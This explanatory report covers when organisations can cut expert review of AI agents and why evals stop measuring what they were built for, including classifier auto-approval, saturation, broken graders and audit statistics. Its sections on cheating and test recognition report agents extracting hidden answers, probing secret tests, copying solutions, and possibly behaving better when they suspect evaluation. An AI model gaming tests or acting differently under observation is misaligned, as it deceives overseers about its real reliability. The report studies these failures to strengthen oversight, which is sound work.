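Anthropic argues that the classifier does better than users actually do, which is a lower standard than careful review. Its evidence comes from the experiment with 1,053 testers and from real sessions in May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it.

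Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic rated harm on a ten-point scale and counted it as serious from 7, the level assigned to deleting rows from a live database. Manual sessions had the higher rate at every level of severity.

The comparison involves real stakes, unlike the experiment, but Anthropic didn't assign users to the two modes at random. Before August, users had to turn on auto mode themselves. If cautious users kept manual approval because they worked on live databases, their sessions would contain more serious accidents however well they reviewed. The bias could also run the other way, because an agent in auto mode can work for longer and so has more chances to do damage.

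The two percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so they can't show which mode does more harm in total. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. At the reported percentages, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto sessions would include serious harm. Auto mode would have the lower percentage but a larger number of harmful sessions overall.

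The grading model could also be wrong, and the figures leave out any harm that the safety systems failed to flag. Still, the experiment and the production data both favor the classifier, and they have different weaknesses. Together they make a decent case that the classifier is better than routine clicking, but they don't show that it is better than an engineer who reads each command carefully.

For many users, switching to auto mode probably added a check. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had set Claude Code to run any shell command without asking, and another 43% had set rules that were almost as permissive. Auto mode suspends those rules, so the classifier checks the commands. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were bypassing the checks entirely to avoid constant prompts. The classifier blocks something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions.

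Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The 11% miss rate in the experiment with testers may be acceptable for files that the user can restore, but not for a live customer database with no backup.

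### What would bring the reviewers back?

By autumn 2026, neither Utah nor Anthropic had reported a case where it cut expert review, found that errors rose, and restored the review. Their plans for restoring it are therefore untested, and some are vague.

Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and the agent can't make progress. Dangerous actions that the classifier fails to recognise don't add to either count, so they don't trigger a return to user approval.

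Utah's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time but sets no error rate at which Doctronic would go back from Phase Three to Phase One. The tighter rules for blood thinners came from public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, who had noticed the drugs on the list. Outside experts can find such problems before anyone is hurt, but only if they can see what the system is allowed to do.

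Pharmacists give Utah another source of warnings, because they would still handle every prescription after physicians stopped reviewing each one. Doctronic has to label each AI-generated renewal, and a pharmacist can send any of them to a physician. From Phase Two, the company must report how often pharmacists and patients do this. A sudden rise would be a reason to bring back full review. But pharmacists don't see the AI's whole conversation with the patient, and they too will probably check less carefully if the first thousand renewals look fine.

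The contract company should decide what would trigger a return to full review before it cuts review, while nobody has a saving to defend. Suppose it audits 50 unreviewed summaries a week and returns to full review if the lawyers find three or more serious errors in four weeks. If 0.75% of those summaries have serious errors and the lawyers catch 60% of them, they would find three or more by chance in about 6% of four-week periods, or less than once a year on average. If the error rate rose to 3%, the company would return to full review within four weeks about 70% of the time.

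## Why does an eval stop measuring what it was built to measure?

Audits of live work are slow to reveal a decline, so a company deciding how much to review will also want to use its evals. Suppose the contract company's eval has 50 contracts, each with criteria that lawyers wrote, and the agent passes 49 of them. How well that score predicts the quality of next week's summaries depends on whether the criteria are right, whether the agent did the tasks in the intended way, and whether next week's contracts resemble the 50. Any of these can change while the score stays at 49.

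### Scores near the top

An eval is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, became saturated in 14 months. The best system solved about 5% of the problems at launch in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

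Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that between those dates GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%. Claude Fable 5 then reached 88% in June 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch had just corrected errors in the test's problems, and every model did better on the new version, so part of the rise came from the corrections.

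The corrected set has 43 problems. Two are public, and Epoch scores models on the other 41, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A score of 97.6% therefore means 40 correct answers, and a later model can gain at most one more. Luck can also hide differences in skill at this level. A model that solves 97% of such problems has a 29% chance of a perfect score, and one that solves 99.5% has an 81% chance. If both got perfect scores, the results wouldn't show that the first fails six times as often.

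There are still many math problems that AI can't solve. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of the same GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open problems (3%) and that four other models solved none. For now, the eval is too hard to rank those four models. Tier 4 can't rank the best models either, because it is too easy for them.

Scores also rise more slowly near the top, because only the hardest tasks remain, so a big improvement can look small. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, which makes code-review software. Qodo wasn't impressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first, because its evals gave the model a single attempt at short tasks and the model had improved on longer ones.

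For the contract company, a perfect score is good news about the agent, but by the rule of three, 50 passes out of 50 can't rule out an error rate of 6%. That is far above the 1.7% below which a check costs more than it saves. A perfect score also doesn't help the company choose a model, because an agent with a 2% error rate passes all 50 contracts 36% of the time, and one with a 0.5% error rate does so 78% of the time.

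### Broken tasks and graders

When scores stall below 100%, the remaining failures may come from the test. If a share b of the tasks reject correct work, and the agent succeeds on a share a of the sound ones, its score is

score = (1 − b) × a

With 5% broken tasks, a perfect agent scores 95%. The same 5% hardly affects the results of a weak agent, but accounts for most of a strong agent's failures:

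| Success on sound tasks | Score | Share of failures due to broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 8% |
| 80% | 76% | 21% |
| 98% | 93% | 72% |
| 100% | 95% | 100% |

This happened with FrontierMath, where Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists the models that gained a point from the repairs, and all of them were versions of GPT-5 Pro or GPT-5.2, among the strongest at the time. The faults hadn't lowered weaker models' scores, because those models couldn't solve the problems anyway.

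Much larger repairs followed. An AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all four tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and the final update in June addressed errors in 42% of them. In Tier 4, the update corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If the grader rejected correct answers to all 19 of these problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version. Forecasters might have mistaken a plateau at that score for a limit of AI. Model rankings stayed similar after the update, so the old version had still been useful for comparing models.

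OpenAI found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems that METR's maintainers reviewed patches for. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test imported a function named "get_annotation", which wasn't in the problem description, so a correct program with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

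The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had struggled with, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If nobody can solve those 82 fairly and the other 418 are sound, the highest score a model can fairly earn is about 84%. The best published score, which had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, was already close to that limit.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and found 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole test was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could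 be higher, because the reviewers didn't look at the 445 tasks the filter passed.

Models must have passed some of the broken tasks, because the best score was 80.3% and nobody could have scored above about 70% if every broken task rejected correct work. One reason is that some tests are too lenient and let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers picked this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in how people read the scores, but Epoch found a comparable share of faults in a test of its own.

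Faults in an eval can hide much of a system's ability. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers. The grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some results were random, so they couldn't be reproduced exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%.

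An eval that is too strict is easier to notice than one that is too lenient. Anthropic advises that if a leading model fails a task in all 100 runs, the task is probably broken. But people rarely investigate a pass. If the contract company's eval wrongly fails three good summaries, the company may keep paying for review it doesn't need. The company may stop a review it does need if the eval passes a summary with the wrong notice period. To find wrong passes, lawyers have to read some of the summaries that passed.

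### Answers in the training data

Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include an eval's tasks and answers. This is called contamination, and it makes a model's score reflect memory as well as ability. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its problems come from public software projects. The original fixes, the release notes and discussions of the benchmark are all online.

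OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the task never mentioned. The model produced the name from memory, and its reasoning included the detail that the setting had appeared around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software.

OpenAI then tested for contamination directly. It gave GPT-5 each problem and its solution, and 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered. All three models tested (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced specific details of some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's ID to recite details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5 might have given answers away while asking, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. The test shows that the models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI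 also found evidence that this made them more likely to succeed, but didn't report how many points of the score came from memory.

Another test compares a model's scores on tasks its developer could have seen with its scores on tasks the developer couldn't have seen. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the three easier tiers, while Epoch AI withholds the other 53. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the shared problems in these tiers and 42% of the held-out ones. On Tier 4, the model did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the shared ones.

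Neither difference was statistically significant, which is only mildly reassuring. With 53 held-out problems, chance could plausibly explain any gap smaller than about 15 percentage points, so contamination that raised scores by five or ten points would probably go unnoticed.

Dates can show more clearly whether a model could have memorised a solution. Nobody had published a solution to any of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős as of August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then can't have memorised one. For later models, Epoch plans to leave out any problem that somebody solved before the model's training data ends.

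The contract company's eval is less exposed to contamination because its contracts are private, unless a supplier trains on them. But the company can create a similar problem if its engineers keep rewriting the agent's instructions to raise the score on the same 50 contracts, as can happen with an AI judge's prompt. As with contamination, the sign is that the agent scores better on the old contracts than on 50 new ones of the same kind.

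### Too few hard tasks, and agents that cheat

METR measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task that an agent is expected to complete in half of its attempts, where length is how long a skilled person needs. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating its success rate to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

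The curve needs tasks on both sides of the crossing point. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a news site. If an agent's horizon is that long, a few runs can change the result by many hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests were checking. The result depended on what METR did with those runs:

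| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR already had too few long tasks, and leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of them. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

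METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which is reasonable for deciding whether to trust an agent. But this may underestimate what the agent can do, since a model that found a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task without cheating. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so the score partly depends on that wording.

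The contract company would face the same choice if someone left the lawyers' reference summaries in a folder the agent could open. Suppose the agent passes 38 contracts honestly, passes 10 by copying, and fails 2. Its score is 76% if copying counts as failure, 96% if it counts as success, and 95% if the company leaves those 10 contracts out. Only at 76% would the company see from the score that something is wrong. Live work has no reference summaries to copy, and the 10 contracts provide no evidence of how the agent would do without them.

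Such leaks happen in practice. Anthropic has seen Claude gain an unfair advantage in internal evals by reading the records of earlier attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Models differ a lot in how often they cheat. CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, puts the probability of cheating at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. These figures come from CheatBench's own tasks and may not predict cheating elsewhere. Still, a company that changes supplier could see its eval score rise because the new agent takes more shortcuts. The company would have to read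 the trajectories of passing runs to find out.

Longer tasks should make the measurements more stable. METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" in their report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

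### Agents that recognise a test

An eval predicts an agent's live performance only if the agent behaves the same way in the eval as in live use. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, though it didn't publish how often this occurred.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evals and some from real use, and asked models which were which. The score was the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group 0.92. Both did better on records of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Models have improved a great deal since then, so 0.83 is probably too low for the best current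 models.

An agent that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, and nobody has published evidence that agents summarise contracts more carefully when they suspect a test. But the effect on a decision could be large. Suppose an agent makes serious errors in 0.5% of contracts when it thinks it is being tested and in 2% otherwise, and it recognises 80% of the eval's contracts as tests. The eval would show an error rate of about 0.8%, well below the company's threshold of 1.7%, while the true rate in live work would be above it. Adding more contracts of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the true rate.

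The obvious sign that an agent suspects a test is that it mentions one in its written reasoning, but an agent can suspect a test without writing it down. METR makes a similar point about misconduct in general. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and would worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training can teach models to evade monitoring.

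Random audits of live work largely avoid this problem. If the company chooses which summaries to audit after the agent has written them, the agent can't know which ones a lawyer will read. A higher error rate in those audits than on similar eval contracts would suggest that the agent treats tests differently, though it could equally mean that the eval contracts are easier.

### Experts who change their standards

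The experts who write an eval's criteria may change their minds about what they want. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). Their tool, EvalGen, helps people create automatic graders. It suggests criteria for a task and writes several candidate checks for each, as code or as instructions for an AI judge. The user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

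Nine people who build language-model software for a living tried the tool. They needed criteria before they could grade outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Some added a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't imagined. Others reinterpreted an existing criterion to fit what the model tended to produce. The study was small and qualitative, so it shows that this criteria drift happens and how, but not how much it raises or lowers a score.

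The two changes move the pass rate in opposite directions. Suppose a lawyer at the contract company notices that the summaries leave out the deadline for objecting to a renewal, and starts failing every summary that omits it. The agent's pass rate drops although its work hasn't changed. If lawyers instead get used to vague descriptions of indemnities and stop objecting to them, the pass rate rises. The second change is more dangerous for a company that wants to cut review, because it looks like the agent has improved.

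Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models in LLM Evaluation*, compared the criteria people set before seeing any outputs with those they set afterwards. They recommend involving domain experts early. Doing so may reduce later surprises, but experts can't list every fault before seeing it.

SWE-bench Verified is a similar case. Three experts reviewed each problem in 2024 to remove unfair tests, yet later reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 500 problems that remained. The later reviewers were different people, so this isn't purely criteria drift. But they started with problems that a strong model kept failing, and an unfair test is much easier to spot when you can see a correct solution that failed it.

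The company can measure criteria drift by mixing 50 summaries from the spring into the lawyers' current work without telling them. If the lawyers passed 46 of them in April and pass 41 in October, their standards have changed, because the summaries are the same. Some verdicts would differ anyway because graders are inconsistent, so the company should check whether most of the changed verdicts moved in the same direction.

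### Contracts the eval doesn't cover

An eval is a sample of the work from when it was built. If a company bought a property business and the extra leases raised its agent's overall error rate, the agent's eval score would stay the same unless someone added leases to the eval.

Changes in policy are harder to spot because the contracts look the same. The company might decide that every summary must say whether the customer can transfer the contract. The old criteria don't check for this, so an agent that ignores the new policy will still pass all 50 contracts. If the criteria also penalise unnecessary detail, an agent that follows the policy might score lower.

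When a company adopts a new tool, an eval may no longer measure the agent's live work at all. Evals often run on a frozen copy of the company's data so that results are repeatable. Suppose the company moves its contracts to a new database, which stores amendments in a separate folder. The agent could keep finding every amendment in the frozen copy while missing them all in the new database.

People also give an agent different work once they trust it. Sales staff who started by sending it two-page renewals may move on to 80-page framework agreements or contracts in French. The good record that led them to trust the agent may then no longer apply to the work it does.

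Choosing different tasks can change a score even when the model stays the same. When METR (2026) replaced its task suite and testing software in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Time horizon can also be a misleading unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

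Some evals differ from real work from the start, because it is easier to build tasks that a program can grade. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and it found that agents did worse on messier ones. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update included a task that asked models to design new evals, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

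In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues from usage data published by OpenAI and Google that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because employees choose which tasks to give an agent and may save the hardest ones for it.

The contract company could take 100 random contracts from last month and count how many are of a type that isn't in the eval. If 15 are, the eval doesn't cover 15% of the work. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% on the types in the eval and 10% on the others would have an overall error rate of 1.9%, nearly four times the rate measured on the eval.

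### A judge that changes

If an AI judge grades the eval, updating the judge's underlying model can change an agent's scores even when the agent hasn't changed, because the new model may apply the same instructions differently.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou documented a large change of this kind in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. They tested question answering, not grading, and current models are far better at arithmetic. But anyone using GPT-4 as a judge that spring could have seen its grading change unexpectedly too.

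An update to the judge also invalidates the correction the company worked out for the old version. In the earlier example, the judge passed 92% of summaries, which was six points too high, so the corrected pass rate was 86%. Suppose the new version passes 95% of the same summaries. If the company still subtracts six points, it will report 89%, even though the summaries haven't changed. If the agent's pass rate had really fallen by three points at the same time, the reported rate could stay at 86% and hide the decline.

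This problem is the easiest to detect. The company can store 500 old summaries and have the judge grade them again every month. The summaries don't change, so if their grades shift by more than the judge's usual variation between runs, the judge must have changed. This check is especially important if the agent and the judge use the same supplier's model, since one update could change both on the same day.

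### Signs to look for before cutting review

| Cause | Sign | What it means for a decision to cut review |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Every new version scores within a task or two of the top | The score can't show that errors are rare enough, or which of two good agents is better |
| Tasks that reject good work | A strong agent fails the same task in every run | The company may be paying for review it doesn't need |
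| Tasks that accept bad work | Experts find errors in work that passed | The score is no reason to cut review until experts have checked a sample of passes |
| Contamination | The agent recites answers, or does better on old tasks than on new ones of the same kind | Only results on unseen tasks count as evidence |
| Too few hard tasks | One or two results move the score a lot | Experts should keep checking the long and complex cases |
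| Cheating | The trajectory shows the agent using leaked answers or bugs in the test | Those runs can't count as passes, and the agent may need closer supervision |
| Recognising a test | The agent mentions a test, or does worse on similar live work | Random audits of live work should outweigh the eval |
| Criteria drift | Experts grade old outputs differently from before | A higher pass rate may reflect lower standards |
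| Change in use | More live cases have no counterpart in the eval | Experts should keep checking the types of work that the eval doesn't cover |
| Change in the judge | The judge grades stored outputs differently from before | Scores from before and after the update aren't comparable until experts have checked the new judge |

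## How are evals and workflows kept current after deployment?

An eval stays useful only if people keep comparing it with live work and correcting it. Published accounts differ in the details but describe roughly the same cycle. At the contract company, it would have seven steps:

1. The company samples trajectories from live work.
2. Lawyers read them and name the failures.
3. Lawyers and engineers turn the failures into eval tasks.
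4. They repair or retire faulty tasks.
5. Lawyers relabel part of the gold set.
6. The company rechecks the AI judge against the new labels.
7. It reruns the eval on the current agent and on any agent that might replace it.

### From a live failure to a test

A practitioners' guide, hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025), suggests reading at least 100 new trajectories every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week in between, mainly unusual cases such as very long sessions. These numbers are rules of thumb, not experimental results.

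At the contract company, 100 random trajectories would include only about two serious errors, too few to show the different ways the agent fails. So the lawyers should also read summaries that a reviewer rejected or a user complained about. They should keep these separate from the random sample, because only the random sample shows how common a failure is.

In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend that reviewers first write free-form notes on each trajectory and then group the notes under named failures. For example, "missed the second amendment" and "took the price from an old order form" might both go under "used a superseded term". Ideally, one person has the final say on the names. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) describes a tool that updates the list of failures as the expert writes notes, searches earlier records for each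 new pattern, and picks the next examples to read.

The label given to a failure should also show who can fix it. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe how Meta evaluates agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. They separate cases where the agent had the information and failed from cases where the business never supplied it. For example, if the contract company's agent misses an amendment because nobody uploaded it, a better model won't fix the problem.

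Not every failure justifies a revision. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system that checks shipping documents. The system groups similar errors and starts a revision once a group has five cases. A typical revision changes one or two rules, and the team then tests the new rules on past cases. Waiting for five cases keeps the team from rewriting the rules after every isolated error, but the contract company should act sooner because each of its errors costs $5,000.

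For each new task, Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution that passes every grader, which proves the task is solvable. It also recommends including cases where the behavior being tested should not occur. For example, if every new contract in the eval had unlimited liability, engineers could raise the score by having the agent report unlimited liability everywhere, so the eval also needs contracts that cap liability.

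Reading trajectories also reveals faulty tasks. Anthropic describes tasks in METR's time-horizon test in which agents were told to reach a stated score but passed only if they exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions failed, and so did worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

New tasks usually start in a capability eval, which measures what the agent can't yet do reliably. Once the agent passes nearly all of them, they move to the regression suite, where the pass rate should stay close to 100%. For example, the agent might get 6 of 20 leases with many amendments right in March and 19 in September. The company would then rerun those leases after every change and look for harder ones.

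A single failure in the regression suite may be due to chance. An agent that passes each of 100 tasks 99% of the time will fail at least one task in 63% of runs of the full suite. The company should rerun a failed task several times before blaming the latest change.

### Rechecking the labels and the judge

Reference answers can become outdated as agents improve. Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher, sells an AI assistant for lawyers called CoCounsel. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that lawyers preferred CoCounsel's response to the expert-written reference on nearly 40% of 50 complex tasks. This is the vendor's own account, but it suggests that a grader that rewards similarity to the reference can mark down a better answer.

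When the judge and a person disagree, Meta may correct the label, clarify the guideline or change the judge. The company also tests its human reviewers every two weeks on cases with known answers, and has reassigned reviewers more than 70 times as a result. After investigating poor results on one product, it raised the share of failures caught in review from 58% to 80%.

Meta's judge also shows why an old judge needs checking. It had been in production for over a year when Luo and Gao's team first compared it with independently audited labels. Its net detection rate, the share of bad conversations it flags minus the share of good ones, was −0.02 for failures of the agent's ability. The judge therefore flagged bad conversations no more often than good ones, even though the scores of its individual parts had all looked acceptable.

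Repeated audits and revisions raised the rate to 0.55. Luo and Gao can't tell which changes helped, because the team revised the guidelines, the judge and the reviewers' training over the same period. The audit later stopped being informative about the human reviewers, because their labels all matched the audit's. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect.

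A low net detection rate also makes a decline look smaller than it is, since

measured change = net detection rate × true change

Suppose the contract company's judge flags 70% of wrong summaries and 5% of good ones, a net detection rate of 0.65. If the agent's error rate rises from 2% to 5%, the share of flagged summaries rises only from 6.3% to about 8.3%.

Even a small change to the judge's instructions calls for a new check. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes of doctors' appointments. In that audit, changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79%.

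The recheck should include work with omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues also cite a test of eight judge designs that could barely tell a complete medical note from the same note with a fact removed. Telling the judges to check for completeness didn't fix the problem, but checking each fact in the transcript against the note helped somewhat. The contract company could delete the liability clause from 50 good summaries and count how many the judge rejects.

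### Keeping scores comparable

Adding harder tasks lowers the score even if the agent hasn't changed. The company therefore needs to give each version of the eval a number and run the old and new agents on both versions. Suppose each version has 100 contracts, 60 of which stay the same:

| | Old version | New version | 60 shared contracts | 40 new contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 96 | 71 | 58 | 13 |
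| New agent | 97 | 84 | 58 | 26 |

If the company had tested the current agent only on the old version of the eval and the new agent only on the new one, the score would have dropped from 96 to 84, and the better agent would have looked worse. On the old version, the two agents' scores are too close to show which is better. On the 40 new contracts, the new agent passes twice as many as the current one, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

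The company also can't convert old scores into new ones by subtracting a fixed number, because the new version lowers the current agent's score by 25 points and the new agent's by 13. If it can no longer run an older agent, it can compare only that agent's results on the shared contracts.

Those 60 contracts are the frozen core, which nobody changes. Thomson Reuters also keeps a frozen core, according to *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026). A frozen core shows whether an agent has become worse at familiar work, but both agents in the example already pass nearly all of it. If a core task is faulty, the company should drop it from the core and from all past results so that the scores remain comparable.

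The company also needs a hidden reserve of contracts that the engineers never see and that the company uses only to decide on releases. Suppose the reserve has 30 contracts and the engineers test ten versions of the agent on it, each of which passes 84% of such contracts in the long run. The best of the ten will score about 93% on average, just by luck. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that a sealed set stops being independent once its results guide revisions, and that rotating the cases doesn't prevent this.

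Running several agents on several versions can be slow. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes a way to shorten a 519-question eval of a data-analysis agent at Meta, which took about three hours per run. The method ranks the questions by difficulty, divides them into 200 groups and runs one question from each. The estimated score was within 1.4 percentage points of the full score on average, which is accurate enough to detect a 13-point difference but not a 1-point one. The paper recommends running the full eval periodically and choosing the questions again after a material change to the agent.

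They also tried reusing past results for questions that the agent nearly always passed or failed, but this was less accurate than running a random selection of the same size. Reusing results is also risky in a regression suite, because a reused pass can't show that the agent has started to fail.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing the grader's version with each result. The contract company should also store the versions of the agent and the eval. If a score changes, the company can then see whether the grader, the agent or the eval also changed that week.

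### How quickly an audit detects a decline

Evals can't cover every new kind of contract, so the company also audits live work. Suppose the agent's normal error rate is 2%, the lawyers check 100 randomly chosen summaries each week, and the company raises an alarm if they find seven or more errors. If the lawyers catch every error and the rate stays at 2%, there will be a false alarm in 0.4% of weeks, or about once in five years.

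If the rate rises to 5%, the lawyers find seven or more errors in only 23% of weeks, so the alarm takes 4.3 weeks on average to go off. During that time, the agent makes 30 extra serious errors a week. The rule is slow because it counts only the current week's errors. Five errors a week for three weeks in a row is strong evidence of a decline, but it doesn't set off the alarm.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from week to week. As *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) explains, it keeps a running total of how far results exceed their normal level, minus a small allowance, and never lets the total fall below zero. If x is the number of errors found this week, the company could use

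new total = max(0, old total + x − 3)

The 3 subtracted each week is the two errors expected in a normal week plus an allowance of one. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 5. If the lawyers find 2, 5, 4 and 5 errors in four successive weeks, the weekly totals are 0, 2, 3 and 5. The alarm sounds in the fourth week, although no week came near seven errors.

| Alarm | Share of errors lawyers catch | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 5% |
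|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more errors in a week | 100% | 246 weeks | 4.3 weeks |
| CUSUM, subtract 3, alarm at 5 | 100% | 206 weeks | 3.1 weeks |
| 7 or more errors in a week | 60% | over 4,000 weeks | 32 weeks |
| CUSUM, subtract 3, alarm at 5 | 60% | over 4,000 weeks | 15 weeks |
| CUSUM, subtract 2, alarm at 4 | 60% | 187 weeks | 4.4 weeks |

With perfect reviewers, CUSUM detects the decline just over a week sooner than the simple alarm. It helps more with smaller declines, detecting a rise to 4% in 5.2 weeks on average, compared with 9.4 for the simple alarm.

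Missed errors matter much more than the choice of chart. If lawyers catch 60% of errors, they find 1.2 a week in normal times and 3 after the rise, so a limit designed for perfect reviewers is far too high. The last row in the table shows that the company can recover most of the lost time by basing the limit on the number of errors its lawyers find. But if the lawyers' catch rate falls while the agent gets worse, the chart may show no change, and only planted errors would reveal the problem.

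A lower limit detects declines sooner but causes more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026) tested this with simulated changes in medical risk models. With the limit at four standard deviations, CUSUM detected 41 of 48 changes and raised false alarms in 11 of the 48 runs. With the limit at eight, it detected 38 and raised false alarms in 3 runs.

Each additional chart also adds false alarms. If the company kept ten independent charts, one for each of ten contract types, and each gave a false alarm every 206 weeks, the company would get a false alarm about every 21 weeks. The company would also need enough audited summaries of each type for the charts to work.

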